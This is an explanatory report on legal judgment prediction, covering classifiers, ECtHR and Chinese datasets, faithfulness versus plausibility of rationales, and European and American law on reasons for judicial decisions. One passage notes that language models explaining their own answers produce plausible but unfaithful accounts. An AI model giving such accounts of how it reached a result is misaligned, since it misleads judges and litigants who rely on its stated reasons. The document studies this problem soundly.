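# Explaining legal judgment prediction: what courts and reviewers would need from a rationale

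## What is legal judgment prediction, and what counts as an explanation of it?

Legal judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from a text that describes the case, usually the facts section of a judgment, where the court recounts what happened. The prediction comes from a text classifier, which is software that learns from thousands of decided cases how to assign a new one to a category. Recent work often uses a large language model instead.

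Models predict different things for different courts. In the Chinese competition described in *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), 601 teams had to predict the relevant articles of law, the charge and the prison term from the facts of a criminal case. For the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), the usual question is whether a state violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) covers the UK Employment Tribunal, where the label for each claim is a win, a loss or some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. In research on Indian appeals, such as *Vichara* (2026), the label is the outcome of the appeal. Some researchers, including Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) in *From Dissonance to Insights*, call the task case outcome classification.

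That second name is arguably more accurate. A lawyer predicts a judgment before the court decides, but most of these systems work on decided cases, using text that the court wrote to accompany its decision. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used data suitable for predicting a decision in advance. A facts section is a poor substitute for what the parties knew beforehand. Each side contests the other's account and witnesses change their evidence before the court settles on a version and keeps the parts that matter to the legal rules it means to apply. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, therefore separate three tasks that the field calls "prediction": forecasting an outcome, identifying it in the text of a judgment, and sorting judgments by outcome. The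 difference matters for explanations too, because a paragraph that a system picks out as evidence may have been written by a judge who already had the result in mind.

### From a document to a probability

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to turn the document into numbers. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) measured how often each of the 2,000 most common words and short phrases occurred in a case. From past cases, the program learned a weight for each word or phrase, positive if it went with violations and negative if it went with their absence. It then used the weighted sum to predict the outcome.

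Neural classifiers represent the text in a richer way than counts do. In the system from *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021), a language network converts each paragraph of the facts into a list of numbers. Further layers adjust each list based on the other paragraphs and merge the lists into one for the case. A final layer turns this into a number between 0 and 1 for each of 40 Convention articles, which is treated as the probability that the article is at issue. In classifiers that allow only one label per case, the probabilities sum to 1. A language model can make predictions without explicit probabilities. Watson and colleagues instructed one to return a single word for each claim. None of these procedures includes a separate step in which someone could check the application of a legal rule to the facts, which is why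 explaining their predictions is a problem.

Researchers usually report performance as an F1 score. For one label, precision (P) is the share of cases given that label that really have it, and recall (R) is the share of cases with that label that the classifier found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In the tribunal data of Watson and colleagues, 48.8% of claims are losses. A classifier that always predicted "loss" would be right on almost half of the claims, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.22 because it would score zero on the other two labels.

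### A short history

Attempts to predict court decisions predate the software now used for it. Kort (1957), in *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically*, used some of the US Supreme Court's decisions on the right to a lawyer to assign a numerical value to each influential fact, then used those values to predict the other decisions. Kort deliberately set aside the Court's stated reasoning and worked from facts and votes, so predicting a decision was separate from giving reasons for it from the start. Nagel (1963), in *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively*, compared three statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases. The review by Eliot (2020), *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, traces this work up to a model that correctly predicted 70.2% of Supreme Court outcomes over nearly two centuries. Much of this work relied on variables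 coded by hand. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues used the text itself and reached an average accuracy of 79% on 584 ECtHR cases, split equally between violations and non-violations. Large Chinese and European datasets followed in 2018 and 2019, along with neural classifiers that could use them. By 2023, researchers were also prompting language models to write out legal reasoning together with a prediction.

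### How the European Court of Human Rights works

Much of the evidence about explanations comes from the ECtHR, which sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints that one of 46 states has breached the Convention. Almost all complaints come from individuals, according to the Court's *The ECHR in 50 questions*. Applicants must first have tried every effective remedy in their own country. On the application form, they state the facts and name the rights they think the state has violated, according to the Court's *Questions & Answers*. The Court first checks whether the complaint is admissible. If it is, and the parties do not settle, the Court rules on the merits, deciding whether the state violated the article at issue. A finding of violation binds the state, but the Court is not a court of appeal and cannot quash a national decision.

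Researchers can predict different stages of this sequence. Chalkidis and colleagues predict the allegations, meaning the articles an applicant invokes, while other studies predict the violations the Court finds. Xu and colleagues prefer to predict violations with the allegations already given, since the Court normally examines only the articles the applicant has raised.

ECtHR judgments suit this research because they have separate sections for the facts, the law and the outcome, and set out the facts in numbered paragraphs that a system can cite. But the published judgments are a small and unusual part of the Court's work. In 2025 the Court decided 38,573 applications, only about 7,000 of them by judgment, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*. It delivered 914 judgments, some covering many applications, and found a violation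 in 816 of those judgments.

### One case and three kinds of explanation

Consider an invented criminal case. Suppose the law defines theft as dishonestly taking another person's property, and robbery as theft in which the thief deliberately uses force on someone in order to take the property or get away with it. The facts section reads:

1. The accused and the owner of a phone were waiting for a night bus outside the central station.
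2. The owner put her phone down on the bench beside her.
3. The accused took the phone.
4. He pushed the owner, who fell and bruised her wrist.
5. He told the police that the push was accidental, because he had slipped as he turned to leave.
6. An hour later, police officers found the phone in his coat.

A classifier assigns 0.85 to robbery and 0.15 to theft, its two candidate charges. Both charges require fact 3. Fact 4 could make the theft a robbery, but only if the push was deliberate, which the accused denies in fact 5. What would count as an explanation of the 0.85?

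One kind of explanation is a highlighted rationale, which consists of words, sentences or paragraphs that a method selects from the input as evidence for the prediction. Here it might be facts 3 and 4. A highlight adds no words, so the reader has to work out why the passage matters. That is easy enough for fact 4. If the method highlighted fact 5, the reader could not tell whether the denial had lowered the probability of robbery or the word "push" had raised it.

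A written explanation is new text, now usually generated by a language model, such as "The accused used force on the owner in order to take her phone, so the offence is robbery." Some systems produce a chain of such steps, or a legal syllogism that applies a rule to the facts to reach a conclusion. This reads much more like a reason. But the example adds a purpose for the push ("in order to") that appears in none of the six facts, and it leaves out the accused's denial.

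A legal justification applies a rule to established facts and answers the opposing case. For a robbery conviction, it would have to state that robbery requires deliberate force, find that this push was deliberate, and give grounds for rejecting the account in fact 5. The six facts offer very little for that last step, since they mention no witness or camera footage. Because the prosecution bears the burden of proof, a court with only these facts could justify a conviction for theft but would struggle to justify one for robbery. The classifier's 0.85 reflects how courts labelled similar texts in the past and is not evidence of whether this push was deliberate.

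A written explanation can amount to a legal justification if it does all of this correctly, but fluent prose doesn't guarantee that it does. Medvedeva and McBride asked that explanations be grounded in law, concern future judgments and pass a suitable test of soundness, and in 2023 they knew of no system whose explanations met all three conditions. They did not think every user needs that much. A lawyer can supply the legal argument independently, while someone without a lawyer cannot, and a system that replaced a judge would have to give reasons that the losing side could challenge. (What the law requires is a separate question.) In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken (2021) argue that if a predictor has anything useful to offer a judge in an individual case, it is the explanation and not the prediction.

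### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale can be good in two different ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. In legal work, the people whose judgment matters are mostly lawyers.

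The phone case shows that a rationale can be faithful or plausible without being both. Suppose that most of the robberies in the training data happened near the central station, and that the classifier's 0.85 comes mainly from the words "central station" in fact 1. Those words are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no legal bearing on the outcome. A rationale that highlights fact 1 is then faithful, but no lawyer would find it convincing. A rationale that highlights facts 3 and 4 is plausible, because a lawyer would look at those facts first, but it is unfaithful. Someone checking the prediction would wrongly conclude that it depended on the push, and would not expect the probability of robbery to drop sharply if the same events took place at a village bus stop.

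The 2016 ECtHR study offers something close to an explanation that is faithful but unconvincing. Aletras and colleagues grouped related words into topics and listed the topics with the most weight. For Article 6, the right to a fair trial, the second strongest sign of a violation was a topic whose most common words were "court", "applicant", "article", "judgment" and "case". The list describes the model accurately because the model uses these weights to make its predictions. The researchers interpreted the topic as being about delay and the enforcement of national judgments, and they cited cases that fit, but that reading is hard to reach from the words alone.

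The opposite failure, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is more worrying because nothing in the explanation alerts the reader to it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on the explanation. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce convincing text, but that text is not necessarily linked to the decision. Language models that explain their own answers raise the same concern. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train these models makes their explanations plausible by default, whether or not they are faithful.

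A rationale can also be both faithful and plausible without justifying the prediction. If the classifier did rely on fact 4, highlighting that fact would be faithful, and a lawyer would agree that it is the right place to look. But the highlight would still leave the accused's denial unanswered.

Both properties are harder to measure than to define. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted passage and checking how far the probability of the predicted outcome falls. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

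For plausibility the obvious approach is to ask lawyers, but lawyers disagree with each other. The standard measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose a case has six facts, and one lawyer marks facts 3 and 4 as relevant while another marks facts 3, 4 and 5. They agree on five of the six facts, or 0.83. Two people marking at random, one marking a third of the facts and the other half, would agree 0.5 of the time. The lawyers' agreement exceeds chance by 0.33 out of a possible 0.5, so kappa is about 0.67. Xu and colleagues describe values from 0.2 to 0.4 as fair and from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate.

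The gap between the two properties also appears in practice. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested highlighted rationales for ECtHR predictions for both. The rationales had strong faithfulness scores, but the model's "reasons" for predicting a violation differed substantially from those of legal experts.

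## What does the law require of reasons when software helps decide a case?

Courts give reasons so that the losing party can see whether the judge dealt with their case and can decide whether to appeal. A higher court needs those reasons to check the result. In Europe the duty to give reasons rests largely on Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. The article does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights derived the duty from the right to a fair hearing, in cases where national courts had not made clear why people lost.

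Those cases did not involve software, but they bind the court giving judgment whatever tools its judges use. A judge who consulted a prediction would therefore still owe the parties the usual kind of reasons.

### What the Strasbourg cases require

In October 1984 a Greek military court convicted an air force officer, Constantinos Hadjianastassiou, of disclosing military secrets and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, according to the judgment on BAILII. A military appeal court upheld the conviction but gave him a much shorter sentence. He wanted to appeal again on points of law, but he had to file before he received the text of the decision, so he could argue only that the judges had misapplied the article under which they convicted him. The Court of Cassation rejected this as vague because he had not identified a specific defect in the judgment, according to an earlier decision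 in the case published on lagen.nu. In Hadjianastassiou v. Greece (1992), the European Court of Human Rights found the proceedings unfair. National courts must state their grounds clearly enough for the accused to appeal effectively, and reasons given after the filing deadline do little to make that possible.

The leading case on how much a court's reasons must cover is *Case of Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR). A landlord sued to evict a tenant who had installed gaming machines in his bar. The tenant replied that the machines had been there for almost 28 years and that the landlord had only 15 years to sue. The Spanish appeal court found for the landlord without mentioning the time limit. *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus*, an Estonian guide to human rights law from inimoigustegiid.ee, summarises the ruling: courts need not answer every argument in detail,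 and the extent of the duty varies with the nature of the decision. But the time-limit argument could have decided the case alone. Because the appeal court did not address it, nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected it or overlooked it, and the ECtHR found a violation. The ECtHR applied the same test in a 2021 tax case, also from Spain. ECHR Case Law's *Lack of reasoning of a tax court regarding the basic claim* describes the rule as a duty to reply specifically and explicitly to arguments decisive for the outcome.

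Juries are harder to fit into this scheme because they usually give no reasons. A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murder by answering "yes" to a few brief questions, worded identically for him and his co-defendants. In *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber, the European Court of Human Rights' largest formation, found the trial unfair. It did not object to unreasoned verdicts as such, and according to Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury*, reasons were not central to fairness as long as other safeguards let a convicted person understand the verdict. A later opinion on Lexploria says these safeguards can include the presiding judge's directions on the law or the evidence and precise, unequivocal questions to the jury. In Lhermitte, a later Belgian case, the Court looked at the proceedings as a whole and accepted an unreasoned verdict. ECHR Case Law's *Conduct of proceedings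 enabled the defendant to understand* explains that the jury's "yes" on guilt implied that it considered the defendant responsible for her actions.

Taxquet is the most interesting of these cases for software because a jury is opaque too. It could support an argument that a court may rely on an unexplained prediction if the safeguards around it are good enough. In the phone case, though, a judge could ask a jury two precise questions: did the accused push the owner deliberately, and did he do it to take the phone or get away with it? If the jury answered yes to both, the accused would know it had rejected his story about slipping. The classifier's 0.85 is a single number for the whole charge, so he could not learn the answer to either question from it. Highlighting fact 4 would not satisfy Ruiz Torija either, because the denial in fact 5 could decide the charge and so needs a reply.

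### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. One reason for the Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

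The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a fairly detailed reading of point 8(a), with examples:

| Tool used by a court | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning or the decision, even in small claims | High-risk |
| Finds similar past cases and suggests text for the decision from their outcomes | High-risk |
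| Selects precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt, unless it also makes substantive recommendations on admissibility |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts the draft seems not to address | Exempt, if it does not suggest how to resolve them |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it | Outside point 8(a) |

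A judgment predictor built for judges would almost certainly be high-risk on this reading. A system can fall within point 8(a) without recommending a decision, and requiring a human to review its output does not exempt it. It is less clear whether a tool that only highlights passages is high-risk. The Commission treats searching and organising a file as harmless but suggests that software that selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript may be different. Highlighting passages to show a judge which facts matter looks closer to selecting than to searching.

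The exempt tool, which checks a draft, helps with the problem in Ruiz Torija because it flags an unanswered point and leaves the answer to the judge. A predictor with highlights instead gives an answer first and then the passages that go with it.

Tools for lawyers are outside point 8(a). The European Commission reasons that parties and their representatives do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Nor does an expert appointed by a party, though an expert working under a court's instructions may count as acting for the court. So the same predictor could be high-risk when a company sells it to courts but not when it sells it to law firms, even if a judge later reads an argument that the software helped to write. Article 25 of the Act gives some protection against a court borrowing the law firm's version, because whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk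 takes on the provider's duties.

The Act covers prosecutors mainly under its separate list of law enforcement uses. It covers alternative dispute resolution only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, which includes most arbitration but excludes mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement.

The European Commission states in the general principles part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively. This could matter for point 8(a), where the Act joins "researching and interpreting" to "applying the law" with "and". The Commission treats either activity as enough, but a provider could argue that the text requires both. A predictor that goes from the facts to an outcome probably does both anyway. The final version of the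 guidelines is due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026).

### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, here the court, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's limits and, "where applicable", any technical means of explaining its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to competent people, and to tell those affected when a listed system makes or assists with decisions about them.

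These duties give judges information about a tool, but they don't require its provider to give a legal argument for each prediction. The person on trial gets little beyond notice that the tool exists.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the system's output. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even when a human makes the final decision. A court would therefore have to explain both its judgment and what the software contributed to it. Ordinary judicial reasons may not mention the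 software at all.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these duties. The text on EUR-Lex shows that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those sections (Articles 6 to 27) include the classification rules and the duties on transparency, oversight and notice. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus left unchanged any date it did not specifically amend. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

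It is doubtful whether anyone can yet use the Article 86 right to an explanation against a court. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed. The revised Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A litigant could answer that Annex III already lists judicial tools, and that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have named it. On a literal reading, however, a court that bought a predictor in 2026 and never changed it might owe no explanation under the Act until August 2030.

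Providers also have few official standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The others were still in development. Until they are published, there is no agreed technical test of whether a rationale lets a judge "interpret" a prediction.

### What data protection law adds

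The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted that phrase in Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check.

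The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result, so that she could express her view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be concise and intelligible enough. Telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

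This requires an explanation to describe what the system actually did, which is closer to a demand for faithfulness than anything in the Strasbourg cases. A counterfactual explanation would also be useful in the phone case, where it could show the accused the "central station" shortcut.

A criminal defendant could not rely on this judgment, though, because the GDPR does not cover the prosecution of crimes. That comes under Directive (EU) 2016/680, whose right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions. In civil cases, the difficulty is that Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a judge normally makes the decision. However, in an earlier case, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A court that followed its predictor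 almost automatically might therefore come within Article 22, but this is an inference from credit scoring.

### Loomis and the American approach

The best-known American case concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. It raises many of the same problems as software that predicts judgments, because a court used it in deciding a sentence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high COMPAS risk scores, which the judge cited when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method of calculating them secret. He also objected that they described groups of offenders and took account of his sex.

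In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but restricted the use of risk scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely remain in the community. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include warnings to the judge, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as disproportionately risky. The court found that the secrecy did not violate due process because Loomis could check the answers and public records on which his scores were based. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

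The demand for independent reasons is sensible but easy to satisfy. A judge swayed by the score can usually find other factors in the file that support the same sentence. Those reasons will be plausible whether or not they are faithful to how the judge decided. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. An appeal court will struggle to enforce that distinction because it sees only what the judge wrote down.

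Idaho later addressed secrecy more directly. Its 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment opens the documents and data used to build such tools to public inspection. Defendants may review the calculations behind their own scores, and companies cannot invoke trade secrets to block disclosure in a criminal case. This gives the defence much more to test than Loomis had, but it is a state law about bail and release, so it does not cover every program a judge might consult.

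### Prediction in and around the courts

Chinese courts have gone further than most in building software into their work. The main national document is the Supreme People's Court's Opinions of December 2022 on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the judicial field. The Opinions encourage tools that retrieve similar cases, help draft documents, and warn when a decision deviates from the usual result. Such a warning is close to judgment prediction in practice, because the software has to estimate what courts normally decide in similar cases. The Opinions prohibit AI from deciding cases in place of judges, limit its output to reference use, and call for systems that people can interpret and test. But a judge who gets a warning has much more reason to justify departing from the usual result than to question following it.

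In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy that forbids district courts from using AI tools to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. Judges and staff may use approved tools for limited purposes, under human supervision. The policy is stricter on prediction than China's rule, which allows judges to use the output for reference.

In France, Article 33 of Law 2019-222 of 23 March 2019 prohibits reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The law does not forbid predicting the outcome of a case from its facts, but it does stop a company from telling a client that a named judge tends to favour employers, even if a classifier could learn this from published judgments. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban because such profiles could put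 pressure on judges and lead litigants to choose their court strategically.

French law also bars courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. Under the same 2019 law, an online mediation or arbitration service may not rely on an algorithm alone. If it uses one, it needs the parties' express consent. It must also be able to explain to them, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case, which is a stronger duty than the one that applies to most courts' own software.

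### Requirements for a rationale

None of these laws specifies what a rationale for a predicted judgment must contain. They bind courts or the companies and authorities that use software, and most of the requirements below extend a decision-maker's duty to cover the material the decision-maker relies on.

| A useful rationale would | Legal support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cite specific facts in the record | Hadjianastassiou: courts must state their grounds clearly enough to permit an appeal | Binding on courts; inferred for rationales |
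| Tie those facts to the elements of the offence or claim | Taxquet: precise questions can make an unreasoned verdict understandable | Inferred; the case treats such questions as one possible safeguard |
| Answer contrary evidence and arguments | Ruiz Torija: courts must reply to decisive arguments | Binding on courts for decisive arguments; inferred for rationales and for other evidence |
| Reveal any forbidden ground | Article 14 of the Convention on discrimination; the French rule on personality assessments; the limits in Loomis | The prohibitions bind within their own jurisdictions; the duty to reveal is inferred |
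| Reflect how the system reached the result | C-203/22: the procedure and principles actually applied | Binding for automated decisions under the GDPR; inferred for advice to a judge |
| Let the affected person understand and contest the result | Taxquet on understanding; C-203/22 on contesting; Article 86 of the AI Act on explanation | Binding within each source's scope; the present reach of Article 86 is uncertain |

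Faithfulness is the requirement with the weakest legal support when a judge reads a predictor's output and then decides, which is how a predictor is most likely to be used. In the Strasbourg cases, the court examines the reasons given in the judgment, and the GDPR's explicit rule covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring faithfulness here because it covers the software's role even when a human decides. But a court can describe that role accurately, for instance by disclosing that the judge consulted a predictor and agreed with it, without knowing which facts produced the prediction.

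## Which datasets are used, and what do their labels record?

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so a rationale for its prediction can explain only what those labels record. If the label is the article that an applicant invoked, even a perfect rationale shows only why someone would invoke that article, not whether the state breached it.

Most researchers get their labels by downloading published judgments and extracting the outcome with pattern-matching rules. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, did this with Chinese criminal judgments, keeping only cases with a single defendant and dropping charges and law articles that appeared fewer than 30 times. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, collected judgments of the Supreme Court of India from 1947 to April 2020. They took each label from the closing passage that announces the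 decision and removed that passage from the text. For the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), Chalkidis and colleagues extended a dataset from 2019, and *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of seven English-language legal datasets, includes a simplified version of the extended dataset. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) presents PredEx, a set of Indian appeals with explanations from legal experts. Yamada, Tokunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Japanese Tort-case Dataset for Rationale-supported Legal Judgment Prediction*, had people with legal training read and mark every judgment.

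| Dataset | Court | Size | Input | Label | Reference rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | Chinese criminal courts | 2,676,075 cases | Facts section | Law articles (183), charge (202) and prison term | None |
| ECtHR, 2019 | ECtHR | 11,478 cases | Facts section | Articles violated, if any | None |
| ECtHR, 2021 | ECtHR | About 11,000 cases | Facts section | Articles alleged and articles violated, out of 40 | Paragraphs the Court cites; one expert's marks on 50 cases |
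| LexGLUE version | ECtHR | About 11,000 cases | Facts section | Articles violated (Task A) or alleged (Task B), out of 10 | Not part of either task |
| ILDC | Supreme Court of India | 34,816 cases | Whole judgment except the decision | Appeal accepted or rejected | Five experts' marks on 56 cases |
| PredEx | Supreme Court of India and high courts | 3,044 cases in the test set | Case proceedings | Appeal granted or dismissed | Experts' explanations |
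| Japanese Tort-case Dataset | Japanese lower courts | 3,477 judgments | Undisputed facts and both sides' arguments | Tort or no tort | Whether the court accepted each argument |

Chinese cases are the most studied, appearing in 78 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, while at least 27 papers tried to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) describes a Chinese dataset, CAIL-Long, with 1,129,053 criminal and 1,099,605 civil cases. In India, NyayaAnumana is the largest prediction dataset, but ILDC is still the standard benchmark, according to *Falkor-IRAC* (2026). TathyaNyaya, also from India, focuses on the facts of each case, and Swiss-Judgment-Prediction covers appeals to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court.

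A dataset's size can be misleading because a few common outcomes make up most of its cases. In CAIL2018, the ten most common charges account for 79.0% of cases and the ten rarest for 0.12%. One of the neural networks that Xiao and colleagues tested got 97.6% of charges right, but its recall averaged over all the charges was 21.4%, so it missed about four in five cases of a typical charge. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the system would treat someone accused of an unusual offence.

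### What a label leaves out

The two ECtHR tasks in LexGLUE have the same input, but a classifier predicts which articles the Court found violated in Task A and which articles the applicant said were violated in Task B. In an example from Chalkidis and colleagues, an applicant contends that police officers beat him after his arrest, which points to Article 3, the prohibition of torture. This contention is almost a complete rationale for Task B, where the label records only what the applicant alleged. It is not enough for Task A, because the Court would still have to decide whether the beating happened, and the deciding fact, perhaps a medical report, may be in another paragraph.

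*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) compares Task B to sorting texts by topic. It also finds that a classifier can do well on Task A largely by recognising the topic. This is because a few articles make up much of the data, and once an applicant has alleged a violation of one of them, the probability that the Court found a violation can be very high. The paper proposes giving the classifier the allegations along with the facts, an approach Xu and colleagues also prefer. According to *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), this version of the task is easier than Task A.

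*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses Task B, which it describes as the simpler of the two tasks. Chalkidis and colleagues argue that predicting allegations could help applicants work out which articles to invoke. But Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, doubt that predicting a list of articles is useful in practice, because the articles are already known once the applicant has filed. The tool could in principle help someone who has not yet filed, but it was trained on facts sections, and a case has no facts section at that stage.

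Criminal datasets have a similar gap between the charge and guilt. In the phone case, the classifier can choose only robbery or theft, and both labels apply only if the accused committed an offence. Highlighting the push may explain why it chose robbery, but there is no label for a case the prosecution failed to prove. *The Judge Variable* (2025) criticises models in this line of research for putting acquittals and prison sentences under a single label. It suggests that this may be why they predict sentences much worse than the legal basis of a conviction, where F1 scores reach the high 90s.

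In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a roadmap for AI in the courts that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, argue that datasets for Korean criminal procedure should treat guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence as separate targets. They regard the choice of target as a design decision with legal consequences. They also found no Korean study of judgment prediction co-written by an engineer and a lawyer, which may help to explain why so few people had raised this point.

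In the phone case, the proposal would require three rationales. The rationale for guilt would have to address the evidence that the accused took the phone dishonestly and pushed its owner deliberately. The one for the provision would explain why those findings amount to robbery. The one for the sentence might mention the bruised wrist and the quick recovery of the phone, neither of which bears much on guilt. With one combined label, a reviewer can't tell which of these decisions a highlighted passage is meant to support. However, the Korean scheme would need enough acquittals in the data for a model to learn what a failed prosecution looks like.

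In India, one judgment often decides several appeals. Malik and colleagues labelled a judgment "accepted" if any of its appeals succeeded, so a rationale for that label might concern a minor appeal in a case where the main one failed.

### Wrong labels in the ECtHR data

Most of the non-violation labels in the 2019 ECtHR dataset are wrong. Namazov and colleagues found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases with that label were true non-violations. In 2,612 of the others, the Court had declared the application inadmissible, so it never ruled on whether the state had violated the Convention. Errors also came from what the researchers call implicit violations, where the Court's conclusion did not match the keywords used to detect a violation when the dataset was built. The test set had similar errors, with 382 true non-violations out of 1,024. The 2021 dataset is much more accurate, with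 726 of the 762 non-violation labels in its training set correct.

How serious this is depends partly on how one reads an inadmissibility decision. Namazov and colleagues exclude all such cases because the Court did not examine the merits. Medvedeva and colleagues count applications that the Court rejected as inadmissible "based on merit" as non-violations, and argue that these are clearer examples than cases that reach a full judgment. That seems reasonable for a complaint with no substance, but not for one that arrived after the deadline, since the state may well have violated the applicant's rights. A classifier trained on both kinds of case learns to predict "no violation" from signs of a late application. A rationale that highlighted the relevant dates might then be faithful, and might even give a legally sensible reason for rejecting the application, but it would not be a reason to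 find that the state had respected the Convention.

To build a corrected dataset, Namazov and colleagues downloaded about 390,000 records from the Court's database, up to December 2025, and kept 89,000 that were in English and had usable metadata. A legal expert helped them write filters to exclude inadmissible applications, cases that the Court had struck out or had no jurisdiction to hear, and cases where it had upheld a government's preliminary objection. They counted an award to the applicant as a sign of a violation even if the conclusion did not use the word "violation". They also removed cases in which the Court found the same article both violated and not violated, which can happen because one article may contain several requirements.

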